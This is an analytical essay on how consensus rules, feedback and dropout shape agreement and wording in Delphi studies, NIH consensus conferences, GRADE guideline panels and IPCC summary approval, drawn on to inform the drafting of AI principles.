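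Webbe and colleagues' counts suggest that lukewarm support was common. In the gastroschisis project, 39 outcomes got a score of at least 6 from over 80% of participants, but only 25 got a score of at least 7 from over 75%. So at least 14 outcomes failed the 75% rule even though fewer than a fifth of participants had scored them 5 or lower. The newborn project had at least 23 such outcomes, roughly a quarter of everything that the 75% rule removed. Because this is a minimum, the true share could be much higher.

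Someone in a core outcome study who gives an outcome 2 out of 9 thinks it does not belong on a short list of essentials, but rarely thinks that measuring it would be wrong. Someone who votes against a principle on AI testing, however, may well think the principle would do harm. The core outcome studies are therefore strong evidence that high thresholds shorten lists, but weak evidence that they remove contested issues in particular.

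A Delphi study can also report the items that miss its consensus threshold. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* set a threshold of 85% and reported the statements that missed it as areas of divergence.

### What feedback does to the vote

*The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, warns that feedback summarising the whole panel's ratings hides differences between groups. Brookes and colleagues tested two kinds of feedback in a randomised trial within each of their three projects. Half of the participants saw only their own group's first-round ratings, either patients' or professionals', while the other half saw both groups' ratings, shown separately.

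Participants changed their ratings about equally often with either kind of feedback, but the resulting lists differed. An item was kept after the second round if it met the 70/15 rule within a group. Between 3% and 22% of items passed with one kind of feedback and failed with the other. The largest difference was among colorectal cancer patients, who rated 46 items. Nine passed with either kind of feedback, six passed only when patients had seen just each other's ratings, and four passed only when they had also seen the professionals' ratings.

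Patients initially gave "passing blood" an average score of 7, while professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who saw only patients' ratings scored it 7 or higher, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' ratings. With a 70% threshold, the feedback patients saw determined whether they kept the item.

Other differences are harder to explain. Professionals rated "lymph node harvest" higher than patients did, yet patients who learned this were less likely to rate it as essential than patients who did not (56% against 74%). Chance probably accounts for some of these results. The colorectal trial compared 42 patients with 44, and across the three projects the randomised groups already differed by ten percentage points or more on 9% to 29% of items before any feedback.

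Seeing both groups' ratings also made patients and professionals agree more often. In the colorectal project, the two groups made the same decision on 74% of items when they saw both sets of ratings and on 65% when they saw only their own group's. In the breast reconstruction project, the figures were 94% and 82%.

*A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues) found no meaningful difference between kinds of feedback in a prostate cancer project. It tested the same two kinds and a third, which combined everyone's ratings in one summary. Patients and professionals made the same decision on 87% to 92% of the 79 outcomes, depending on the feedback, but they had already agreed on 84% to 91% before receiving any, so there was little disagreement to resolve. The trials suggest that the design of feedback matters most when the groups start far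 apart, as is likely when companies, campaigners and governments rate principles together.

Barrios and colleagues studied how the size of a majority affects the next vote by comparing the second and third rounds of their five studies, which 628 people completed. Participants changed only 11% of more than 107,000 ratings. Categories that at least 75% of a panel had called relevant tended to gain support in the next round, while those below 75% tended to lose it. Support shifted more for categories further from 75%.

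A few votes can determine whether a category gains or loses support. The smallest panel had 36 social workers in its final round. If 28 of them (78%) call a category relevant, its support will probably grow, but if 26 do (72%), it will probably shrink. A final vote taken after this kind of feedback can therefore make a panel look more decided than it was at first.

Careless answering cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would pull every percentage towards 50%, and the highest percentages rose further. But the study had no comparison group that voted again without feedback. The organisers had also told panellists to keep the list as short as possible while covering the main needs, which gave them a reason to drop categories with only middling support. "Agreement" here means the share who called a category relevant, so a fall from 30% to 20% brings the panel closer to a consensus that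 the category is irrelevant.

### Persuasion, conformity and dropout

Agreement can rise because people hear a good argument, because they give in to the majority, or because dissenters stop answering. All three can produce the same published percentage, but only the first is a good reason to trust it more.

Researchers have asked participants why they changed their answers. Of the 146 people who changed a score in MacLennan and colleagues' study, 110 gave a reason. The most common reason, given by 56 people, was having had time to reflect, while 36 said that other people's scores had influenced them. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, coded 2,298 reasons from three surveys on cancer treatment. Participants cited time to reflect 482 times. The researchers coded another 424 reasons as vicarious thinking, which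 roughly means considering the question from someone else's position, and attributed 291 of these to seeing other participants' scores.

These answers suggest that participants did more than copy the majority. They are also the answers people would like to give, since few experts will write that they wanted to fit in. A second questionnaire with no information about the group would also give participants time to reflect. In all three surveys that Fish and colleagues studied, more outcomes met the criteria for consensus after the second round than after the first, but the participants' reasons cannot show how much of that increase came from reflection alone.

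Experiments that vary the feedback are a better test of whether arguments cause most of the change in opinion. Barrios and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Gene Rowe and George Wright in which reasons led to less opinion change than medians and ranges did. If arguments caused most of the change, reasons should have had the larger effect. Brookes and colleagues describe a later experiment in which everyone saw reasons but only some also saw statistics. Both groups changed their opinions to a similar degree, but those who saw only reasons agreed with each other less. So the statistics seem to produce some of the agreement by themselves.

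This can be reasonable. A doctor who learns that 90% of colleagues disagree may suspect that they know something. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright distinguish this informational pressure from normative pressure, the pull to do what the group expects, and argue that both remain in Delphi studies even though participants are anonymous. Yielding to informational pressure makes most sense when there is a fact to discover. If 90% of a panel thinks that a company should publish its safety tests, this is some evidence that the principle is sensible, but it may also just reflect who the organisers invited.

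Barrios and colleagues cite several earlier studies which found that people who change their opinion are more likely to move towards the majority. In two of them, Bolger and colleagues (2011) studied people forecasting Australian rules football, and Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori (2016) studied a panel evaluating reforms of farm and forestry policy. The policy study is closer to writing AI principles, since policy experts have to judge what a government should do as well as what is true.

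People can move towards the majority without improving their judgements. In a forecasting experiment, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023, *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*) found that group size affected how likely people were to revise their forecasts, but not how much the revisions improved them. Principles can't be scored against an outcome as forecasts can, so the organisers of a Delphi study on principles see only that opinions moved.

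Dropout can raise agreement without anyone changing their mind. In *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals*, 16 experts answered the first round, 11 the second and 12 the third. At the 70% threshold, an item needed 12, 8 and 9 votes respectively. If 11 of the original 16 had supported an item, it would have failed with 69%. If one opponent had then dropped out, the same 11 votes out of 15 would have been 73%, and the item would have passed. If all five opponents had dropped out, support would have been unanimous.

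There is little good evidence about how often this happens. Brookes and colleagues lost 11% to 26% of participants between rounds. They cite earlier research in which people with minority opinions were more likely to drop out, but they did not test this in their own projects. MacLennan and colleagues compared 13 people who left with those who stayed and found similar average scores (6.0 and 5.8). This is a weak test, because someone can have an ordinary average and still disagree with the panel about particular items. A better test would compare the dropouts' first-round answers with the majority's, item by item. Organisers could also recalculate the first-round percentages using only the people who stayed, which would separate the effect of dropout from that of changed opinions.

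### What happens to the wording

There is little direct evidence on whether Delphi studies make wording vaguer. The trials of scales and feedback measured which items passed, but none measured this. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) warn that Delphi panels can converge on generalised statements that hide the conditions experts would attach to their advice, and that mixed panels may make this worse. They present this as a known weakness of the method and do not measure it. Their experiments instead examine whether a language model can help a small panel reach well-reasoned agreement.

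Rewording can also make a statement more exact. Suppose that 65% of a panel supports "Companies must publish the results of all their safety tests", and that the opponents worry that some results would show people how to misuse a system. The organisers could change the sentence to "Companies should be suitably open about safety tests", or they could keep the original and add an exception for those results. Either version might reach 80%, but the vaguer wording would hide the disagreement. Adding the exception would address the objection and keep the rule specific enough to tell when a company had broken it. Speed and Metwally call this second kind of agreement "conditional consensus", in which ratings vary but the experts' reasons point to shared conditions.

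To find out which kind of rewording is more common, researchers would need the successive drafts and the votes on each one, but Delphi teams often publish too little for this. *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology* (van Zuuren, Logullo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 publications about how well researchers report consensus methods. The details that these publications found missing or inadequate included the feedback after each round and the criteria for dropping items. Only five of the 18 offered guidance on reporting the dropped items. Without the earlier draft, a reader cannot tell whether agreement with a statement rose from 65% to 80% because the experts changed their minds or because the organisers reworded it.

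*Useful but no Oracle* (Bloor, Sampson and colleagues, 2013) is unusual in printing a recommendation as it read before and after the Delphi process. The researchers had studied how Sweden and the UK enforce limits on sulphur in ships' fuel, and they asked seven of their interviewees to help agree on seven policy recommendations. The process had no percentage threshold for agreement. The moderator circulated anonymous comments and revised drafts, hoping to reach a version everyone could accept.

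One draft asked all EU countries to tell the European Commission which ships had broken the EU's fuel rule for ports, so that the violations would appear on Equasis, a public database of ships. The final version kept this request and made it more demanding by listing what each entry should contain, including the ship's name, the place and date of the inspection, and the violation itself. It also explained a limitation in how officials recorded such cases at the time. The added detail would have made it harder for a government to claim that a minimal entry was enough.

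So seeking consensus does not always make a text vaguer or pull it back to existing practice. However, this is only one recommendation, and it was chosen as an illustration. The panel also faced little organised opposition. Only four of the seven members replied in the first round, two replied in the second, and nobody suggested further changes in the third. Three of the seven came from shipping companies or their industry body and had the most reason to resist publishing violations, but only one of them commented at all. The moderator did not treat silence as an obstacle to finishing.

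In the same exercise, two of the four respondents independently proposed an additional recommendation, but it was contested and did not make the final list. Another recommendation, which was uncontested, gained detail.

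## Medical guideline panels

Doctors have to act on medical guidelines, so researchers have studied the wording of guidelines much more closely than the wording of Delphi statements. Many guideline panels state how strongly they recommend something, which lets them express doubt without making the recommendation vague.

### The NIH consensus conferences

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began holding consensus conferences on disputed tests and treatments in 1977. Baratz describes the usual three-day format in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*. For a day and a half, specialists presented evidence to a panel in front of 200 to 1,100 people, who could ask questions and add information. The panel met privately on the first evening to draft its statement. It met again after the second day's presentations and worked until it agreed on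 a text, sometimes into the early morning. On the third day the chair read the draft aloud, the audience suggested changes, and the panel withdrew to decide which to accept. That afternoon it presented the statement to the press.

NIH did not set an agreement threshold for its panels. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Program Function* pointed out in 1990 that "consensus" could mean unanimity, majority rule or something else, and advised each panel to choose a definition before it started. Most panels issued one statement that all their members accepted. Only two statements had included minority opinions by 1990, although the program had produced at least 24 by the end of 1983.

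Critics expected this procedure to produce weak texts. In 1981 the medical editor Drummond Rennie worried about "bland generalities that represent the lowest common denominator of a debate". In 1985 the journalist Robin Henig reported a related criticism, that consensus statements almost by definition lean towards moderate and mainstream views and so cannot embrace minority ones.

Some of the intended readers agreed. *The NIH Consensus Development Program*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, surveyed the heads of family medicine, neurology and oncology departments at American medical schools in November 1992. Of those who knew the program, only 38% strongly agreed that its recommendations were directive enough, with 46% of neurologists and 26% of family doctors saying so. Some of the family doctors complained that research specialists had written the statements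 without knowing the patients seen in general practice. However, few department heads gave strongly negative ratings, and the survey did not compare NIH statements with guidelines from panels that had voted by simple majority.

One department head who had chaired an NIH conference said that minority opinions "get lost in the rush" as the panel tries to finish, sometime after midnight. In the bargaining experiments described earlier, groups that needed unanimity took longer to decide. But an NIH panel had a press conference the next day, so a member who disagreed at two in the morning could either give in or prolong the meeting. More time, or permission to publish a dissent, would have helped this member more than a looser threshold, which would have helped the member's opponents finish sooner.

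Other features of the program made agreement easier before the panel met. NIH first chose "balanced" panels with equal numbers of advocates on each side, but their discussions tended to turn into unproductive argument. It then switched to "neutral" panels and searched the literature to make sure no member had published a position on the topic.

The planners also chose the questions, and under their guidelines they were to avoid any that depended mainly on the panel's value judgments. Of 84 questions from 12 conferences between 1980 and 1982, only five were about economics, law or ethics. The 1983 conference on liver transplants, for example, had to decide whether the operation was still experimental. A great deal of money depended on the answer, because insurers were unlikely to pay for an experimental procedure. The conference's statement did not discuss who should pay, but Baratz cites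 two critics, Gerald Markle and Daryl Chubin, who argued that this issue shaped the statement in ways the participants did not admit.

The public sessions could restore a topic the planners had left out. Before a conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous childhood illness, the planners dropped a question about its link with aspirin because they thought science could not yet answer it. The audience and some panel members raised it anyway, so the panel added a short passage on it. Within a year another government agency, the Centers for Disease Control, had issued a fairly definitive statement on the link.

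### When consensus went too far

The best-known dispute about an NIH statement was over one that critics found too bold. In 1984 a panel on cholesterol and heart disease recommended that all Americans aged two and older eat less total fat, saturated fat and cholesterol. Edward Ahrens, a cholesterol researcher, objected to the panel's "unjustifiable extrapolations" from clinical trials.

Much of the argument was about a trial in which men at high risk of heart disease took either a cholesterol-lowering drug or a placebo. The drug reduced the combined risk of heart attacks and deaths from heart disease by 19%, but its slight reduction in deaths from all causes was not statistically significant. The panel used this result from high-risk men on a drug, together with comparisons between populations, to support a change of diet for women and small children. Another critic, Michael Oliver, blamed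 the short time available, the panel's bias against cholesterol, and the attempt to force a consensus on a highly controversial subject.

So a consensus procedure doesn't always dilute a text. If the members of a panel already lean the same way, requiring unanimity does little to restrain them and can make a contested view look settled. Following the cholesterol statement would have meant large changes for people who ate a typical American diet, but its advice was close to existing recommendations. The panel described its diet as generally consistent with what the American Heart Association already recommended. Ahrens also complained that the statement gave too little detail about the alternative diets.

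### How much the NIH statements varied

In *Variations in the Content and Style of NIH Consensus Statements, 1979-1983*, Kahan, Kanouse and Winkler (1984) analysed 24 statements to find features that might affect whether doctors noticed and followed them. The statements differed mainly in what the researchers called discursiveness, didacticism and scholarliness. Didactic statements give clinicians practical, detailed guidance. The researchers recommended this style because they expected doctors to respond best to recommendations that name specific actions for different kinds of patient.

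All 24 statements came from one program with broadly the same procedure, so the procedure alone cannot explain why some were more didactic than others. The likelier causes are the topic, the strength of the evidence, the questions the planners set, and the people on the panel. The comparison is less informative about the average level of detail, since all 24 might have been more specific if a simple majority could have adopted them.

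Comparing texts from different procedures would require a measure that works on all of them. RAND's *Direct Measurement of Three Stylistic Dimensions* examined whether people could rate a statement's directiveness on a scale. Researchers could use a similar scale to compare AI principles adopted at 50%, 80% and 100% agreement, as long as the raters did not know which was which.

### Deliberate vagueness

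Vague guidelines are less useful to doctors. *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a report by an expert committee of the US Institute of Medicine, cites a study of Dutch general practitioners, who followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague ones 35% of the time. The clear recommendations may have been about easier decisions. But in an experiment that gave doctors descriptions of patients with back pain, a specific guideline led them to order nerve and muscle tests more often when the tests were appropriate, and less often when they were not, than a vague guideline did.

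In 2005, Shlomi Codish and Richard Shiffman published a model of ambiguity and vagueness in guidelines. An ambiguous recommendation has several distinct meanings. "Give A or B and C" could mean giving C with either A or B, or it could allow A alone. A vague recommendation uses a word without clear boundaries, such as "frequently". Punctuation can fix the ambiguity, but someone has to decide how often "frequently" means to fix the vagueness.

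Guideline writers sometimes leave a decision open on purpose. In *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)*, a checklist for such writers, Gupta and Kastner (2021) cite a 2005 model for the idea of deliberate vagueness, which they associate with insufficient evidence or consensus. Their example is a recommendation that some people with type 2 diabetes should test their own blood sugar infrequently.

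Gupta and Kastner propose "once- or twice-weekly" instead, with a note that the evidence did not support any particular frequency and that the panel chose this one by consensus. This wording is more specific and more candid about the evidence, but a panel can use it only if its members agree on a number. If half want weekly testing and half want monthly, they must either use a vague word or disagree openly. Under the checklist, writers should acknowledge and explain any vagueness that remains. With a note like "we could not agree on a frequency," readers would know that "infrequently" reflects a dispute.

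A recommendation may be vague because the evidence does not support a more precise one, rather than because the panel disagreed. Screening for cervical cancer, for example, works when women have it every one to three years. As the Institute of Medicine explains, a panel that picked one interval would satisfy the demand for clear guidance but go beyond the evidence. Vague wording is also common across guidelines developed through many different procedures. In a sample of nearly 1,300 recommendations from a US guideline database, 31.6% did not contain an action that anyone could carry out.

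### Must, should and may

A panel can also soften a recommendation by changing a single verb. The Institute of Medicine describes a study in which Lomotan and colleagues (2010) asked people registered for a US health research conference to rate how much obligation guideline authors intend by each of 12 words and phrases, from 0 (no obligation) to 100 (full obligation). The 445 respondents gave "must" a median rating of 100, with very little variation. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" had a median of 33. The other terms, including "should", fell in between, with wide and overlapping ranges.

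"Should" is therefore convenient for a group that has to agree. Members can vote for a "should" recommendation whether they think doctors need a very good reason to depart from it or see it as a sensible default. The word is very common in guidelines. *Flying blind*, a review of guidelines on monitoring chronic diseases, found that 89 of the 103 monitoring recommendations from England's guideline agency NICE were at the "should" level, 14 were at the "consider" level and none was a "must". Of the 49 recommendations with no direct evidence behind them, 39 were still at the "should" level.

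Guideline authors tend to reserve "must" for legal requirements and for cases where a patient could come to immediate harm, which probably explains its rarity better than high agreement thresholds do. The figures do show that one verb covers recommendations with very different support.

Other guidelines have the opposite problem. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* lists 42 different main verbs in 448 recommendations based at least partly on expert opinion. Readers can't be expected to know whether "consider" is weaker than "suggest", and the writers may not know either. *Evidence-informed language*, a survey of German-speaking medical students and specialists, cites earlier work in which guideline writers disagreed on how often they expected readers to act on a given wording.

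### Strong and conditional recommendations

Many panels try to solve this problem with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organisations have endorsed. A GRADE panel rates how certain the evidence is, then separately decides whether its recommendation is strong or conditional. It usually writes "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for conditional ones.

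The *World Allergy Organization-McMaster University Guidelines for Allergic Disease Prevention (GLAD-P)* defines "strong" and "conditional" recommendations fairly exactly. A strong recommendation means most people in the patient's situation would want the treatment and only a small proportion would not. A conditional one means a majority would want it but many would not, so the doctor should help each patient decide. Governments can adopt a strong recommendation as policy in most situations, but a conditional one requires substantial debate first.

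GRADE originally called conditional recommendations "weak". Some public health panels would not accept the word because they worried that policymakers would treat a weak recommendation as an excuse to do nothing. *Using GRADE methodology for the development of public health guidelines* recounts how one group preparing guidelines on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections switched to "conditional" without changing the definition. Its panellists liked the new word much better and felt more comfortable voting for these recommendations.

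Panels that cannot agree through discussion can vote. In 2008, Roman Jaeschke, Gordon Guyatt and colleagues described one voting method, the GRADE grid. Each member chooses one of five positions: strongly for a treatment, weakly for it, neutral, weakly against it or strongly against it. To recommend the treatment, the panel needs at least 50% of its members in favour and fewer than 20% against. A strong recommendation requires at least 70% of members to choose "strongly for". The examples below apply the rule to five imaginary panels of 20 people.

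| Panel | Strongly for | Weakly for | Neutral | Against | What the panel publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | Conditional recommendation |
| B | 13 | 4 | 0 | 3 | Conditional recommendation |
| C | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | Conditional recommendation |
| D | 13 | 3 | 0 | 4 | No recommendation |
| E | 14 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Strong recommendation |

Panels A, B and C publish the same sentence with the same label, even though panel A is unanimous, panel B has a large enthusiastic group and a few opponents, and panel C is mostly lukewarm or neutral. Panels B, D and E differ by a single vote but publish three different results. Panel E's strong recommendation has as many opponents as panel B's conditional one.

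### Does a conditional recommendation hide disagreement?

The GRADE definitions refer to disagreement among patients, so a panel can unanimously call a recommendation weak because it expects patients to disagree. For example, good trials show that blood thinners reduce the risk of another clot after a first deep vein thrombosis. But the drugs can cause bleeding, and patients differ in how much they mind that risk and the regular tests. The Institute of Medicine cites this as a case where excellent evidence supports only a weak recommendation.

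In other cases the experts themselves disagree. The Institute of Medicine compares three guidelines on whether to test healthy siblings of people with coeliac disease. A society of children's digestive specialists recommended the test, an NIH consensus panel advised against it, and the American Gastroenterological Association left the choice to doctors and patients. They probably valued the benefits and burdens of testing differently. Readers could see the disagreement because the three groups published separately. If these experts had sat on one panel, they might well have settled on a conditional recommendation to discuss the test with a doctor, and nobody outside the panel would have known that some of them opposed testing.

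*Structured decision-making drives guidelines panels’ recommendations ‘for’ but not ‘against’ health interventions* (Djulbegovic, Reljic and colleagues) compared what panel members thought with what their panels decided. It studied eight panels set up by the American Society of Hematology, mostly to write guidelines on blood clots. Members gave their own judgments about each recommendation in a survey, which they filled in during their panel's two-day meeting or shortly afterwards. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when two sets of judgments match perfectly and 0 when they match only as often as chance would predict.

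Kappa for agreement on whether a recommendation should be strong or conditional was close to zero in two panels, between 0.21 and 0.47 in four, and 0.64 in the panel that agreed most. So the published label was often a poor guide to what a particular member thought, even though the panel had just discussed the question using a highly structured system.

These figures may exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose a panel issues 19 conditional recommendations and one strong one, and a member privately rates all 20 as conditional. The member agrees with the panel 95% of the time but gets a kappa of 0, because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which here is also 95%. Reporting raw percentages alongside kappa would show how many of the low scores arose this way.

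The study also found that panel members used the labels differently for positive and negative advice. Each step up a four-point scale of certainty in the evidence multiplied the odds of a strong recommendation by about 3.6 when they recommended a treatment, but certainty made no detectable difference when they recommended against one. People may find it harder to reason about advice against a treatment, or panels may sometimes have good reason to warn strongly against a risky treatment even when the evidence is uncertain. A "strong" recommendation against a treatment therefore may not mean the same thing as a strong recommendation for one.

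Readers therefore cannot tell from a conditional label alone whether the panel was divided. Some would conclude that a panel should make no recommendation when it is divided or has poor evidence. Frontier Science's *When No Guideline Recommendation Is The Best Recommendation In Clinical Practice* summarises an article in *The Lancet* in which Michael Bretthauer and Mette Kalager take this view of cases that lack high-quality evidence. Withholding a recommendation in those cases avoids lending a panel's authority to what may be little more than a guess.

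*Tools GRADE guidelines No Recommendation Possible*, from the resuscitation organisation ILCOR, sets out the argument for making a recommendation anyway, which is that doctors and patients have to decide with or without one. Individual doctors will rarely study the evidence as thoroughly as a panel has, so GRADE encourages panels to put up with their discomfort and make a recommendation. Clinicians seem to want recommendations too. In a randomised trial that presented more than 500 of them with cases where the evidence was sparse, over 80% preferred to get one.

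Doctors can also misread a panel that takes no position. They may take the absence of a recommendation as advice against a treatment, or a neutral list of options as permission to use any of them, when the panel decided neither.

A 2013 World Health Organization guideline shows how a panel can give advice while stating its doubts. The drug bedaquiline was promising for tuberculosis that resists the usual medicines, but the evidence was very limited. In one trial, it raised the cure rate by 26 percentage points and the death rate by 10, with only ten deaths in total. The panel made a conditional recommendation in favour of the drug, explained why the decision had been difficult, and called for more research. Three years later, WHO updated its advice using data from thousands of patients.

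This is a good argument for making conditional recommendations, but it holds only if the panel gives its reasons. Without them, a doctor can see which way the panel leaned but not whether the problem was thin evidence, differences between patients or disagreement among the experts. The Institute of Medicine therefore asks panels to describe and explain any differences of opinion about each recommendation. The National Academies committee made a similar request of NIH in 1990. When its own members disagreed about whether the chair of an NIH panel should also help plan the conference, the committee reported that a majority thought so and that some did not.

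### The 2014 blood pressure guideline

The most prominent recent case of open disagreement on a guideline panel was about when to treat older people for high blood pressure. An earlier US guideline had set a target for most patients of less than 140 for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. In 2014 a 17-member panel, originally appointed as the Eighth Joint National Committee, published a replacement in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. It recommended that doctors start drug treatment in people aged 60 or over only when systolic pressure reached 150, and aim to bring it below that level.

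Five of the 17 members, including Jackson Wright, disagreed and published their minority view in *Annals of Internal Medicine* soon afterwards. They wanted to keep the target of 140 for people in their sixties and seventies, although they accepted a higher one for frail patients aged 80 or over. The majority had relied on trials in which older people benefited from treatment to below 150, and found too little evidence that going below 140 helped them further. The minority replied that there was also too little evidence that relaxing the target was safe. Deaths from heart disease and stroke had been falling for decades, and the minority feared that a higher target would undo some of this progress.

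Both sides had read the same trials. They disagreed partly about whether the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to change the target or those who wanted to keep it.

The panel aimed for unanimity but accepted a two-thirds majority for recommendations based on trial evidence and 75% for those based on expert opinion. If the five dissenters voted against the new target and everyone else voted for it, it received 12 of 17 votes (71%), just enough for two thirds but one vote short of 75%. Under the higher threshold, the panel would then have had to keep the old target, find a compromise or leave the question open. This fits the prediction from voting theory that a higher threshold protects the existing rule, which in this case would have favored the dissenters.

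The panel nevertheless labelled the recommendation "strong" and gave it the top grade. The guideline mentioned that the panel was not unanimous about the target, but a doctor who looked only at the recommendation and its grade would not have known that nearly a third of the panel opposed it. The minority's article gave the names and number of the dissenters, the target they preferred and their reasons.

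Later evidence favored the minority's position. SPRINT, a US trial reported in 2015, studied more than 9,300 people aged 50 or over who had a raised risk of heart disease but not diabetes. Those whose doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 had about a quarter fewer heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events than those whose doctors aimed for below 140, and fewer of them died. They also had more of certain side effects, such as fainting and kidney injury. The trial did not directly test the panel's choice between 140 and 150, but it made a relaxed target harder to defend.

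In 2017 the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and several other organisations recommended a systolic blood pressure target below 130 mm Hg for most adults with high blood pressure, including most older people. The same year, the American College of Physicians and the American Academy of Family Physicians recommended a target below 150 for most patients aged 60 or over, and advised doctors to consider a lower target for some patients at high risk.

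## Government approval of climate science summaries

To measure how a consensus rule affects wording, researchers need the text from before and after the group agreed on it. Delphi teams often publish too little for this comparison, but the IPCC's records make it possible. Its scientists send governments a draft summary of each report, and the governments then agree on a final version sentence by sentence.

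### How governments approve a summary

The IPCC has 195 member governments. Each of its assessments typically takes five to seven years. Its scientists review the published literature in three volumes, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines them. Each volume has more than 1,000 pages, so many more people read its "summary for policymakers", which is usually about 30 pages long.

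Once scientists have finished an IPCC volume, governments send written comments on the draft summary. According to Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, the scientists then have about two weeks to revise it. Government delegates and the scientists then meet for about a week, and the scientists say whether the full volume supports each change the delegates request. De Pryck explains that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without the scientists' consent.

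The authors' role protects the summary better against false statements than against omissions. They can refuse to add a claim that the chapters contradict, but if governments want to drop a well-supported paragraph, the authors cannot argue that its absence contradicts the chapters. In 2014 delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalls that the delegates suddenly became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

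Governments examine the full volume much less closely. They "accept" it, which the IPCC defines as agreeing that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line. After that, the authors change the chapters only to make minor edits or to keep them consistent with the approved summary. Readers can therefore check whether something missing from the summary is still in the chapters.

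Most of the chapters' content is missing from the summary because the summary is short, so the informative omissions are passages that the authors included in the draft and governments removed. Climate Home News' *Saudi Arabia dilutes fossil fuel phase out language with techno fixes* describes one from the 2022 mitigation report. A figure showed that developing countries needed four to seven times more money each year to cut emissions. The United States objected to separating developed from developing countries, while China insisted on the distinction. Governments deleted the figure from the summary, but it stayed in the full volume.

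The figure came up again a year later, when governments considered the longer synthesis report page by page. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Netherlands asked to remove it because governments had not approved it in 2022. China and Mexico said that many developing countries wanted to keep it. This time it stayed, and the United States put its opposition on record. The looser page-by-page procedure may have helped keep the figure in, but the outcome could also reflect that many delegates had gone home and the rest were exhausted.

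The longer report is not completely insulated from changes to the summary. At the same session, Saudi Arabia asked the authors to delete a sentence from the report because the summary no longer included it. An author replied that they had cut it from the summary only to save space.

### Eight summaries before and after

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) is the most thorough comparison of drafts. The comparison covers all eight summaries from the assessments of 2007 and 2013–14, from the draft that governments received for written comment to the published text, excluding words in figures and tables.

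| Summary | Growth in length | Words deleted per 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| Physical science, 2007 | 25% | 7 |
| Impacts, 2007 | 17% | 47 |
| Mitigation, 2007 | 53% | 11 |
| Synthesis, 2007 | 31% | 17 |
| Physical science, 2013 | 20% | 13 |
| Impacts, 2014 | 25% | 12 |
| Mitigation, 2014 | 27% | 33 |
| Synthesis, 2014 | 35% | 9 |

All eight summaries grew. The average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the earlier assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the later one. If governments had reached agreement mostly by cutting what they disputed, the summaries would have shrunk.

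The 2007 impacts summary and the 2014 mitigation summary lost far more text, relative to what they gained, than the others did. Governments approved both in unusually tense sessions. The tension may have caused the deletions, but Mach and colleagues suggest that the authors may also have rewritten these drafts heavily before the meetings, which would have made the drafts harder to approve and the sessions more tense.

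For the 2014 impacts summary, they also had the version that the authors prepared just before the meeting, so they could tell when each change happened. They counted 886 revisions, of which the authors made 598 before the meeting and 288 during it. The revisions at the meeting made up about a third of the total but contributed 46% of the growth in length, so on average each added nearly 80% more words than an earlier one.

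The scientists made the 598 early revisions after reading governments' written comments, from which they also learned which phrases delegates would fight over. Separating these revisions from the other 288 therefore doesn't separate the scientists' influence from the governments'.

Mach and colleagues assigned up to two purposes to each revision. Before the meeting, the most common were clarity (20% of all purposes), scientific rigour (18%) and explanation (12%). At the meeting, policy relevance and comprehensiveness, which includes adding examples, each accounted for 15%. The category that sounds closest to hedging, "degree of qualification", made up 5% of purposes before the meeting and 6% during it. By this measure, governments did not add caveats at a much higher rate during the meeting than the authors had before it.

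However, the people who coded the changes had been closely involved in the process. Katharine Mach assigned purposes to the changes, and Patrick Freeman checked them. Mach and two of her co-authors had helped edit the report whose summary they were studying, and one of the two, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote it. Their experience was useful, since an outsider would often have to guess why a phrase had changed. But none of their 11 categories was for weakening a sentence to suit a government. If an oil exporter obtained a caveat that protected its exports, they could have classified it as "balance" or "policy relevance".

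Outside coders could test this by judging which of the two versions of each sentence makes the stronger claim, without knowing which came first.

The paper's measures of readability don't settle the question either. The paper used software to score how concrete each text's words were, meaning how easily a reader could picture them. The scores rose in five of the eight summaries, which is some evidence against the idea that approval makes language more abstract. But a concrete sentence can still be vague enough for governments that disagree to accept it. For example, "Countries should use suitable trucks" is easy to picture, and governments with opposed transport policies could all accept it.

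### Passages that vanished and passages that survived

Mach and colleagues also measured what happened to nine passages that earlier commentators had singled out as politically sensitive.

| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words in final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | Physical science, 2013 | 132 | 217 |
| Variation between decades, including an apparent pause in warming | Physical science, 2013 | 54 | 128 |
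| Cumulative emissions | Physical science, 2013 | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | Impacts, 2014 | 113 | 259 |
| Fundamental changes in response to climate change | Impacts, 2014 | 163 | 153 |
| Box on dangerous climate change | Impacts, 2014 | 445 | 593 |
| Approaches to mitigation, including ethics | Mitigation, 2014 | 911 | 1,027 |
| International cooperation | Mitigation, 2014 | 677 | 233 |
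| Box on dangerous climate change | Synthesis, 2014 | 156 | 0 |

Six of the nine grew, four of them by more than 60%, so sensitive topics often gained extra explanation. But when governments could not agree at all, the cuts were large. The section on international cooperation lost two thirds of its words, and the box in the synthesis summary was removed.

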